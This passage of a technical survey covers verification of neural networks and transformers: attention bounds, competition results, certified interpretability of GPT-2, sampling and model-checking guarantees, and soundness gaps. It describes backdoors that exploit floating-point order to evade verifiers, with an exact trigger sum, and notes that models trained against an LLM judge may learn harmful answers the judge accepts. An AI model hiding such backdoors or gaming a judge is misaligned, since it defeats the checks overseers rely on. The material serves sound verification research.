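An ordinary layer multiplies uncertain inputs by fixed weights. In attention, the query and the key both depend on the input, so the network multiplies two uncertain numbers. Suppose q and k each lie between −1 and 1. Their product is −1 at the two corners where one number is 1 and the other is −1, so a linear lower bound can be at most −1 there. The centre of the square lies halfway between these corners, so the bound is also at most −1 at the centre, where the true product is 0. Halving both ranges cuts this error to a quarter, but further splitting never removes it completely, whereas splitting can remove the error for a ReLU.

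Bounding q and k separately also ignores how they are related. If both equal x, and x lies between −1 and 1, their product is x² and cannot be negative, but interval bounds allow any value from −1 to 1. A text of 100 tokens can have 10,000 attention scores in each head, and each score in GPT-2 adds up 64 such products.

Limiting each softmax weight separately causes a similar loss because it ignores the fact that the weights must add up to 1. Suppose the limits on three weights are 0.45 to 0.70, 0.20 to 0.50, and 0.15 to 0.40. Taken separately, these limits allow the second weight to exceed the first. But the first weight is at least 0.45 and the third at least 0.15, so the second is at most 0.40, and the first is always the largest.

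A Lipschitz certificate would avoid these calculations, but standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant. For example, a head might receive three tokens with the values x, t and −t, and use each value as query, key and value. At x = 0, the first token's output changes (1 + 2t²)/3 times as fast as x. This factor is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100, so no single constant covers every t. Real transformers rescale their token vectors, which limits t, but the remaining constant can still be large. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) argues that training a transformer to keep this constant small does more harm than good, because the limits become more pessimistic with every layer and prevent a head from concentrating sharply on one token.

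Most work on transformer verification instead aims to find better sets to carry through the network. Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*, extended zonotopes, which are sets made of a centre and independent shifts, to handle norm balls such as ℓ1, which limits the sum of all changes. Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025), in *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation*, write that zonotopes are too simple to follow softmax precisely, so they use a type with added linear constraints and on-or-off shifts. Existing programs take exponential time to compute limits from these sets, so they use Lagrangian duality, in which any permitted choice of multipliers gives a valid limit.

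Memory is another obstacle because standard programs keep all the weights and bounding coefficients on one graphics processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* adapts two techniques for training large models so that α,β-CROWN can divide this data among several processors.

### Vision transformers with 76,000 parameters

VNN-COMP tests attention on two small vision transformers, which divide a CIFAR-10 image into patches and treat each patch as a token. The networks have 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, two or three layers, and three attention heads per layer. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark and replaced layer normalisation, the usual way of rescaling token vectors, with batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear operation after training. The networks classify about 60% and 62% of unaltered images correctly.

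The property is that the label stays the same when each colour value changes by up to 1/255. Each network has 100 images, with a limit of 100 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 instances, or 61.5%. Vibecheck proved 111, PyRAT 70 and NeuralSAT 63. These shares are not certified accuracies, because the benchmark leaves out images whose label an attack could change and images that simple linear bounds could certify.

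ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200. I would not count this as the best result without further evidence, because the competition detects a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, and the α,β-CROWN team had removed nearly all images with known counterexamples. ACT was much weaker on ordinary image classifiers, with 35 proofs on the CIFAR-100 benchmark to α,β-CROWN's 127. On other benchmarks, ten of its answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

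α,β-CROWN proved all 18 instances for VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger of these transformers. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to the difficulty of verification when the architectures and the sizes of the changes differ.

### Attention patterns in GPT-2

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies how attention heads behave in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study what the parts of a network do, and they often describe a head by the token it gives the most weight. They usually observe this on individual texts. Zhang and colleagues prove that the same token keeps the most weight even if every number in the text's embeddings changes by up to ε.

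The method represents the uncertain inputs as polynomials. If q and k both equal x, it stores their product as x² and uses the fact that x² cannot be negative. It also avoids softmax for this property, because the token with the highest score always gets the highest weight.

The table shows how often the top token could be certified. The attack column gives the share of cases in which a search found no way to change the top token, so even a perfect verifier could not exceed it.

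| Network and layer | ε | Certified | Survived attack | Linear bounds | Interval bounds | Time per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 5 s |
| GPT-2, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 0.2% | 26.9% | 22 s |
| GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 0.8% | 10.7% | 45 min |

The method comes within three percentage points of the best possible result in the first layer, but could fall short by as much as 30 points in the second. Zhang and colleagues attribute the larger gap mainly to keeping only 128 of the 6,144 directions in which the input can vary and enclosing the rest in a looser bound.

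The second-layer certificates are also weaker because they depend on an estimated error bound. To reach that layer, the method approximates the first layer by a linear function and adds a bound on the error. Zhang and colleagues have a proven bound but use a tighter one, which they estimate from samples and multiply by a safety factor. They call all their certificates sound, and an attack on 450 cases found no false one, but only the first-layer results are deterministic guarantees.

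Zhang and colleagues calculate that a perturbation radius ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token. The perturbation set therefore contains no text except the original.

Within this limit, the certificates can still distinguish heads that look alike. Previous research had identified two first-layer heads, 0.1 and 0.10, that attend to an earlier copy of a repeated name. On 60 test sentences with ε = 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues certified head 0.10 on all 60 and head 0.1 on only one. Part of the difference was present without any perturbation, since head 0.1 showed the expected pattern on only 36 of the sentences.

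They also certified GPT-2's choice of next token at ε = 0.002. For 45 of 50 texts, they certified that the top choice stayed ahead of the other 19 leading candidates. They could certify this for only 20 texts against the full vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. These figures also depend on the sampled error estimate.

Zhang and colleagues also tested sets that contain real alternative sentences. For BERT-tiny, a much smaller transformer, they enclosed five paraphrases of equal length in one set, up to 3,500 times as wide as the earlier sets. In the first layer, they certified the top token in 43 to 57% of cases for one attention head and 0 to 57% for the other, depending on the paraphrases.

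### Explanations that change with a synonym

Individual neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. To get clearer explanations, researchers train a second network to imitate part of the model using features that are mostly inactive and easier to label. A sparse autoencoder, for example, reproduces the vectors that pass between layers. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) ask whether these second networks remain accurate when someone rewords the text.

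They first attacked the stand-ins for five families of language models. In one example, paraphrasing a request about growing a pathogen changed its leading features from disease to workplace culture. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoders, they compared the 20 most active features before and after each change to the text. In the worst layer, replacing one word with a synonym left an overlap equivalent to about eight or nine of the 20 features, and rephrasing the text completely left about two.

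Their certificates guarantee that each number in the stand-in's output is within δ of the corresponding number in the model's output, for every point in a set of inputs. To build the set, they take the convex hull of the embeddings of each token's synonyms, which avoids listing every combination of synonyms. A verifier can check the guarantee by running both networks side by side and subtracting their outputs.

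Current verifiers cannot propagate the synonym set through all of GPT-2. Ladner and Althoff therefore run the model on altered texts, collect the vectors that reach each layer, and verify that layer on the convex hull of those vectors. The proof covers every point in the hull, but an untested combination of synonyms could produce a vector outside it. Each certificate applies to only one layer and does not cover every rewording of the original text.

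For the sparse autoencoder at layer 1, δ is provably below 1, which is about as large as the changes that rewording causes in the model's own vectors. The differences grow in later layers, and attacks confirm that loose bounds are not the only cause. Training the autoencoder at layer 6 on whole sets reduced the proven bound by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 leading features provably stay among the leading ones. Much of this may come from the model itself, because replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of cases.

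### Replacing the model with an automaton

Agarwal and colleagues translate a transformer into a weighted automaton, a machine with finitely many states and a weight on each transition between them. The automaton computes the weight of a text by multiplying the weights along each path that reads the text and then adding up these products. Unlike transformers, weighted automata have well-understood algorithms for checking their properties and comparing two of them.

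A verifier that can only submit prompts and read the answers needs some such simplification. To prove that a property holds for every prompt, it may have to try them all, because the model could fail on any prompt it skipped. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. This worst-case requirement does not apply if the verifier can analyse the weights or exploit structure in the set of prompts.

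The translation starts with a table in which each row is a possible beginning of a text, each column is a possible ending, and each entry is the transformer's output on the two joined together. If combining a few patterns approximately reproduces the whole table, a small automaton can approximate the transformer. The method works only for one-layer transformers and texts up to a chosen length.

It also runs into the explosion it is meant to avoid. With GPT-2's vocabulary and parts of up to two tokens, the table would have about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns. Agarwal and colleagues' mathematics may be useful for small vocabularies, such as the commands of a simple controller, but it is not yet a practical way to verify a language model.

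Their second contribution is a statistical test that needs only samples of the model's output. If the test accepts, the model's distribution over texts is close to an automaton's, with a stated confidence. They measure closeness by adding up the absolute differences in probability over all texts. If this total is at most 0.01, the probability of any set of texts, such as all those containing a forbidden phrase, differs by at most 0.005 between the two. An engineer could then prove a property of the automaton and transfer it to the model with that margin.

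### Sampling the answers

A simpler statistical guarantee needs no automaton. An engineer draws prompts at random, runs the model on each and counts the failures. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent draws would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

If none of the 3,000 answers fails, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A single failure raises the limit to 0.16%. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the engineer needs about three million answers without a failure.

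The guarantee does not depend on the model's size or architecture, but it applies only to the distribution of the prompts. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a service that answers ten million prompts a day could still fail on 10,000 of them. As with conformal inference for images, an attacker can also search for the failures, here by rewording a request until one version works.

Sampling can provide guarantees against an attacker if the randomness is part of the system, as in randomised smoothing. Suppose a filter classifies a prompt of 20 words as harmful or harmless. It makes many copies of the prompt, keeps five randomly chosen words in each and hides the rest, then classifies every copy and takes a majority vote. If an attacker replaces one word, only the copies that include that word change, which is 25% of them. The vote is therefore safe if the winning class has more than 75% of the votes.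 If the attacker replaces two words, the share of affected copies rises to 45% and the required majority to 95%.

Replacing three words could change 60% of the copies, so no majority is large enough to guarantee the label. Keeping only two words per copy reduces this to 28%, but two words are rarely enough to tell what a prompt means. The certificate covers any replacement words, so it needs no synonym list, but it does not cover insertions that change the prompt's length. It applies to the filter's label, not to the text that a language model then writes.

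Another way to check generated text is to follow the possible answers token by token. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies this type of analysis, called model checking, to language models. PCTL is a logic for statements about probabilities over time, such as "with a probability of at least 99%, no forbidden word appears in the next ten tokens". Because a language model gives an exact probability for each next token, a program can add up the probabilities of whole branches without sampling.

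The number of branches limits how long an answer such a program can analyze. Following the ten most likely tokens for ten steps creates ten billion branches. If those ten tokens have a combined probability of 90% at each step, the branches cover only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the possible answers by probability. The other 65% could all violate the property. Tree analysis therefore suits short answers from a model that gives one token nearly all the probability at each step, and each result applies to a single prompt.

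### Whether "harmless" can be a specification

Counting failures requires a way to recognise them. A program can check whether an answer contains a forbidden word or follows a required format, but no formula defines a harmless answer, so engineers often use another language model as a judge. That model's mistakes affect the guarantee.

Suppose the judge flags none of 3,000 answers as harmful. This limits the rate of answers that the judge would flag to 0.1%. The limit on truly harmful answers rises to 0.125% if the judge misses one in five of them, and to 1% if it misses nine in ten. To estimate the judge's miss rate, engineers need harmful answers of the kind the tested model would write, but the test has not found any. Harmful answers from other models may be easier to recognise. People could check all 3,000 answers instead, but they also make mistakes and disagree about what is harmful.

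A judge can make the specification exact, for example "the judge's harm score stays below 0.5 for every prompt in this set". A verifier could in principle analyse the model and the judge as one network, but the proof would show only that the judge accepts the answers. The cGAN benchmark has the same limitation, because its discriminator judges the generator's images. If developers also train the model to satisfy the judge, the model may learn to write harmful answers that the judge accepts.

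Mangal and colleagues argue that similarity of meaning has no formal definition. Their argument applies even more strongly to harm, which depends on who is asking and what they will do with the answer. For example, the same explanation of drug doses could help a nurse treat a patient or help someone else poison one.

Exact specifications are possible for narrower tasks. In the chatbot case, an engineer could have the system print a fixed statement that it is a machine whenever the safeNLP classifier recognises a question about whether the chatbot is human. The language model would not write that answer, so nobody would have to judge it. The proof would then guarantee the correct disclosure for every question whose embedding lies in a verified box, provided that all the questions in the box ask whether the chatbot is human.

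## From the verified network to the one that runs

A verifier usually analyses a network as a formula in exact arithmetic. The network in a car or an aircraft is a program that rounds its results, so a property proved for the formula can fail for the program. Verifiers themselves contain bugs. People may also believe that a certificate proves more than it does.

### Rounding and the order of additions

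Machine-learning software usually stores numbers in a 32-bit format with 24 binary digits of precision. This format can represent 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but not 2²⁴ + 1, which rounds back to 2²⁴. As a result,

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0, but 1 + (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) = 1.

Every neuron adds up many products. The order of the additions depends on the processor, the software library and the number of images in a batch, and on parallel hardware it can change from one run to the next. Rounding makes the sum depend on this order, so the same weights can produce slightly different scores on different machines. In an ordinary network, this usually changes a label only if two scores are almost equal.

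For *No Soundness in the Real World*, researchers at the University of Szeged hid backdoors in an MNIST classifier. Extra neurons add up fixed numbers, and the sum depends on the precision or order of the additions. When the sum matches the trigger, the network gives wrong labels and its accuracy falls from 98.11% to 0.11%. One of these networks failed when PyTorch ran it on a graphics processor one image at a time, but worked normally in batches of ten.

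The backdoor that is hardest to detect uses this sum in 64-bit arithmetic, which has 53 binary digits:

1 + 1 + … + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³, with 512 ones.

Adding from left to right gives 512. If the program starts with 2⁵³ instead, rounding removes each 1 and the result is 0, which triggers the wrong labels. Careful interval bounds round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so they cover the rounding errors that occur in the verifier's order of additions. But adding from left to right requires no rounding, so the interval contains only 512.

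The researchers tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, in ten configurations. They counted a backdoor as detected if the verifier certified none of the first 100 test images.

| Trigger | Where the backdoor became active | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | At the chosen precision, 32 or 64 bits | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easiest to detect | 5 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |
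| Order of additions, harder | 1 of 8 environments | 6 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest | 0 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |

The precision backdoor is the most practical threat, because a verifier that works in 64 bits can certify a network that fails when run in the common 32-bit format. These attacks matter most to a company that gets its network from a supplier it doesn't trust. They do not show that certificates for honestly trained networks are often false.

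Bounds are sound for the running program if its order of additions is fixed and the verifier follows the same order, precision and rounding rules. For programs whose order varies, the researchers suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. A verifier could avoid that search by allowing for every order at once. By a standard result in numerical analysis, the rounding error in a sum of n numbers is at most about

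(n − 1) · u · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

in any order, where u is 2⁻⁵³ for 64-bit numbers and 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit ones. For the sum above, this is about 1,026, so the widened interval contains 0 and exposes the backdoor. For a 32-bit neuron that adds 1,000 products whose sizes total 10, it is only 0.0006. This allowance would cost little in one layer, although it can grow from layer to layer.

### Verifying the code

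Software verifiers analyse a program's code, including its rounding, and could in principle close the gap completely. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, 912 small C programs with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters.

One of the activation functions is SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), which never decreases in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but the slightly larger input 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994. A proof that relies on the function never decreasing would therefore be wrong for the code.

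On average, the tools gave correct answers for 11% of the programs and wrong ones for 3%, so about one answer in five was wrong. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Supplying the code of mathematical functions such as tanh hardly helped. The tools improved considerably between 2023 and 2024, after Manino and colleagues released the first version of the benchmark. They are still far from being able to verify the networks described in earlier sections.

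### Counterexamples hidden from attacks

In VNN-COMP 2023, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a vision transformer benchmark. The organisers later found that the proofs were unsound. No other verifier had found a counterexample, so comparing the tools' answers could not expose the error.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) solved this problem by training networks to have counterexamples at known points. They generated random inputs of 10 to 75 numbers and, for half of them, chose a point near a corner of the surrounding ℓ∞ ball. One part of the training loss raises the wrong class's score just above the right class's at that point. The other part trains the network to resist attacks everywhere else, using up to 300 recent attacks on each input so that it still resists earlier ones.

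The resulting errors occupy a tiny region. In one network with a radius of 0.5, changing each value of a planted counterexample by an average of at most 0.00026 was enough to restore the right label. Zhou and colleagues then attacked every network with AutoAttack and with projected gradient descent, using 5,000 steps and 1,000 restarts. Of the 260 planted counterexamples, they kept the 206 for which neither attack found a violation.

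Any reported proof for these 206 cases is false. On two networks with average pooling, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported proofs for all ten cases when they split on neurons. Average pooling replaces each small window of an image with its average. Both verifiers used a library, auto_LiRPA, that treated the windows as lying side by side, so it computed wrong bounds when they overlapped. Comparing the two verifiers would not have exposed the bug, because both gave the same wrong answer. The developers have since fixed the bug.

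The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly reported that properties were proven in 19 of 20 cases on vision transformers and in all ten cases on one network with tanh activations. Its developers suspect a problem with an external optimisation program, but the exact cause is unknown.

### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues recorded 1,135 answers in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Of these, 955 came from Agate, an early-stage verifier whose developer reported a last-minute bug in the code that prepares counterexamples. The other 180 came from seven verifiers, including 94 from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. Those 180 make up less than 1% of the answers from the 12 verifiers other than Agate.

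This total combines invalid counterexamples, which raise false alarms, with false proofs, which can hide a danger. It also cannot resolve the doubts about ACT's 200 proofs for vision transformers, which no other verifier refuted.

Benchmarks with known answers can expose more of these errors. One such benchmark, SAT ReLU, consists of networks built from 100 3-SAT formulas whose answers its creator already knows. The competition also includes a version of SoundnessBench. Kaulen and colleagues report that every instance in the 2025 version had a counterexample, so developers knew in advance that any proof would be an error. The 2026 version mixes true and false properties. Five verifiers proved the same 14 of its 60 instances, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 others. The organisers are considering using known answers directly in future scoring.

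The competitions have already changed how they check counterexamples. Earlier ones accepted small violations of the limits on inputs and outputs, to allow for rounding, but this changes the property being checked. In the two-neuron network from the first section, the output y is at most 2 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. With a small tolerance on the inputs, x₁ = 1.00005 and x₂ = 0 would count as a counterexample because y is 2.0001. The proof that y is at most 2 and the counterexample could then both be correct.

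Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to meet its limits exactly. The organisers run the network on that input, using a fixed version of the ONNX Runtime library and an ordinary processor. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and refutes any claimed proof. If the output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the verifier still gets full points, but the counterexample does not refute other tools' proofs. The organisers' run also involves rounding, so the verdict can depend on the software when an output is very close to the limit.

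### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but a claim that none exists requires trust in the verifier. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes directly verifying a mature verifier as nearly infeasible because the software is so complex. Some verifiers instead produce a proof that a much simpler program can check.

The two-neuron network shows how this works. Take the branch-and-bound proof that its output y is at most 2.5, in the part where both neurons' inputs are positive. With f₁ and f₂ as the neurons' outputs, the network there consists of three equations:

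y = f₁ + f₂, f₁ = x₁ + x₂, f₂ = x₁ − x₂.

Adding the three equations gives y = 2x₁, which is at most 2. The proof for this part therefore needs only three multipliers, one for each equation, all equal to 1. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions has no solution. The full proof is a tree of splits with a list of multipliers at the end of each branch, which the checker verifies by multiplying, adding and comparing, without searching.

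*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that these proofs can be enormous because their size depends on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) points out that a method that always produced short proofs would settle a major open problem by showing that NP = coNP. In practice, many proof steps are unnecessary. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that removing them made proofs 37 to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30 to 88%, while adding 7 to 20% to the verification time.

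The checker must also be reliable. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, Marabou's original checker is part of Marabou and uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding can affect it too. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, extended Marabou to write proofs in a standard format that an independent checker, Carcara, can read. Carcara uses exact arithmetic but has not been formally verified. More than 99% of PICID's proofs passed the check. PICID gave one unsound answer, and its proof showed which steps might have caused the error.

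PICID also uses its proofs to speed up the search. When it rules out one part of the problem, it looks for the sign conditions that the proof needed and skips every other part with the same conditions.

Few verifiers produce proofs. PICID handles only ReLU networks, and its proofs do not cover the preprocessing that turns the network and property into equations. The only formally verified checker that Isac and colleagues know of does not support basic optimisations, which limits it to small networks. Ladner and colleagues call mandatory proofs a long-term goal for the competition. Even a checked proof applies to the network in exact arithmetic, so it would not expose the Szeged backdoors.

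### Proving the verifier's rules

Another approach is to prove once that a verifier's mathematical rules are sound for every network. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents ProveSound, a program that does this automatically.

Linear bound propagation, for example, places the line u(z − l)/(u − l) above a ReLU whose input z lies between l and u. If a developer mistakenly writes uz/(u − l), then for l = −2 and u = 2 the line gives 1 at z = 2, which is below the ReLU's output of 2. An automatic solver can find such a counterexample, or prove that the correct rule has none.

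Real rules are harder to check because a bound on one neuron may refer to neurons anywhere else in the network, and the proof must cover every possible architecture. ProveSound replaces the network with a symbolic one that represents every arrangement of neurons a rule could apply to. Its proofs hold for any number of layers, each with millions of parameters.

Developers must first write their rules in ConstraintFlow, a specialized language. The proof covers those rules but not the much larger program that carries them out. The pooling bug in auto_LiRPA shows that code can apply a correct rule to a layer for which it isn't valid. Proof production could catch such an error in an individual answer, but it adds work to every run.

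### Whether certified robustness implies security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security and may even reduce it. Their argument has five premises:

1. A certificate limits how close the nearest input with a different label can be, but does not show that the label is right.
2. An image that an attacker has already altered can also have a certificate.
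3. A deployed system knows neither the true label nor whether anyone has altered the image.
4. A certificate therefore does not distinguish a clean image from an attacked one. Cullen and colleagues call this the paradox of "detection without distinction".
5. Terms such as "guarantee" lead users to expect more protection, so they may neglect other security measures.

They conclude that certificates may produce "security theater", which only looks like protection. As an extreme example, they describe a smoothed classifier that has learned nothing and gives every image the same label with 75% of the vote. With a noise level of 0.5, every image still gets a certified radius of 0.34.

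They also note that an attacker can choose a kind of change that the certificate does not cover, such as a rotation. Certificates can guide an attack by showing where no adversarial example exists, so Cullen and colleagues recommend restricting access to them. But restricting access would not stop an attacker who has a copy of the model and can compute the certificates.

The first four premises are correct, but a system does not need to detect an attack that has no effect. Suppose an attacker can change an image by at most 0.3, and the received image has a certified radius of 0.5. The original lies within 0.3 of the received image, so both have the same label. The system still cannot detect whether an attack took place, but the certificate guarantees that an attack of this size did not change the answer. Cullen and colleagues accept this for attackers who stay within the certified distance.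 If the attacker can change the image by 0.8, the original may lie outside the certified ball, and the system may be certifying the attacker's chosen label.

Certified accuracy also reveals when a classifier gives every image the same label. On a test set with ten equally common classes, such a classifier scores 10%, although its output is certified for every image. Developers can check this before deployment, when they have the true labels.

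The fifth premise is about how users interpret certificates, but Cullen and colleagues offer no measurements of this. They call for research and point to differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee for personal data that can become advertising if companies hide its limits. The concern is plausible, but clearer descriptions of certificates would address it without giving up the proofs.

### What a proof adds to testing

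Cullen and colleagues accept the objection that even partial protection improves security, but they worry that such protection will make developers complacent. A stronger argument for certification is that proofs can rule out failures that testing misses. The networks in SoundnessBench withstood millions of attack steps on each input and still contained errors. A sound verifier could never certify that those errors were absent. On the benchmark's 2026 version, Kaulen's minimal program, which relies on gradient search, found no counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 45. Zhou and colleagues planted the errors, so these results do not show how often attacks miss errors in ordinary networks.

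A certificate can serve as one piece of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For example, it can show that no change of up to two brightness steps per pixel alters a given label. Testers can then stop searching for such changes and focus on whether the label is right, whether the camera meets other kinds of change, and whether the running program behaves like the verified network.

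Cullen and colleagues also point to two security frameworks, ISO/IEC 27001 and the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, that treat risk management as a continuous process. Certificates need continuous review too, because retraining the network requires a new proof, and a new processor or software library may require one if it changes the precision or the order of additions.
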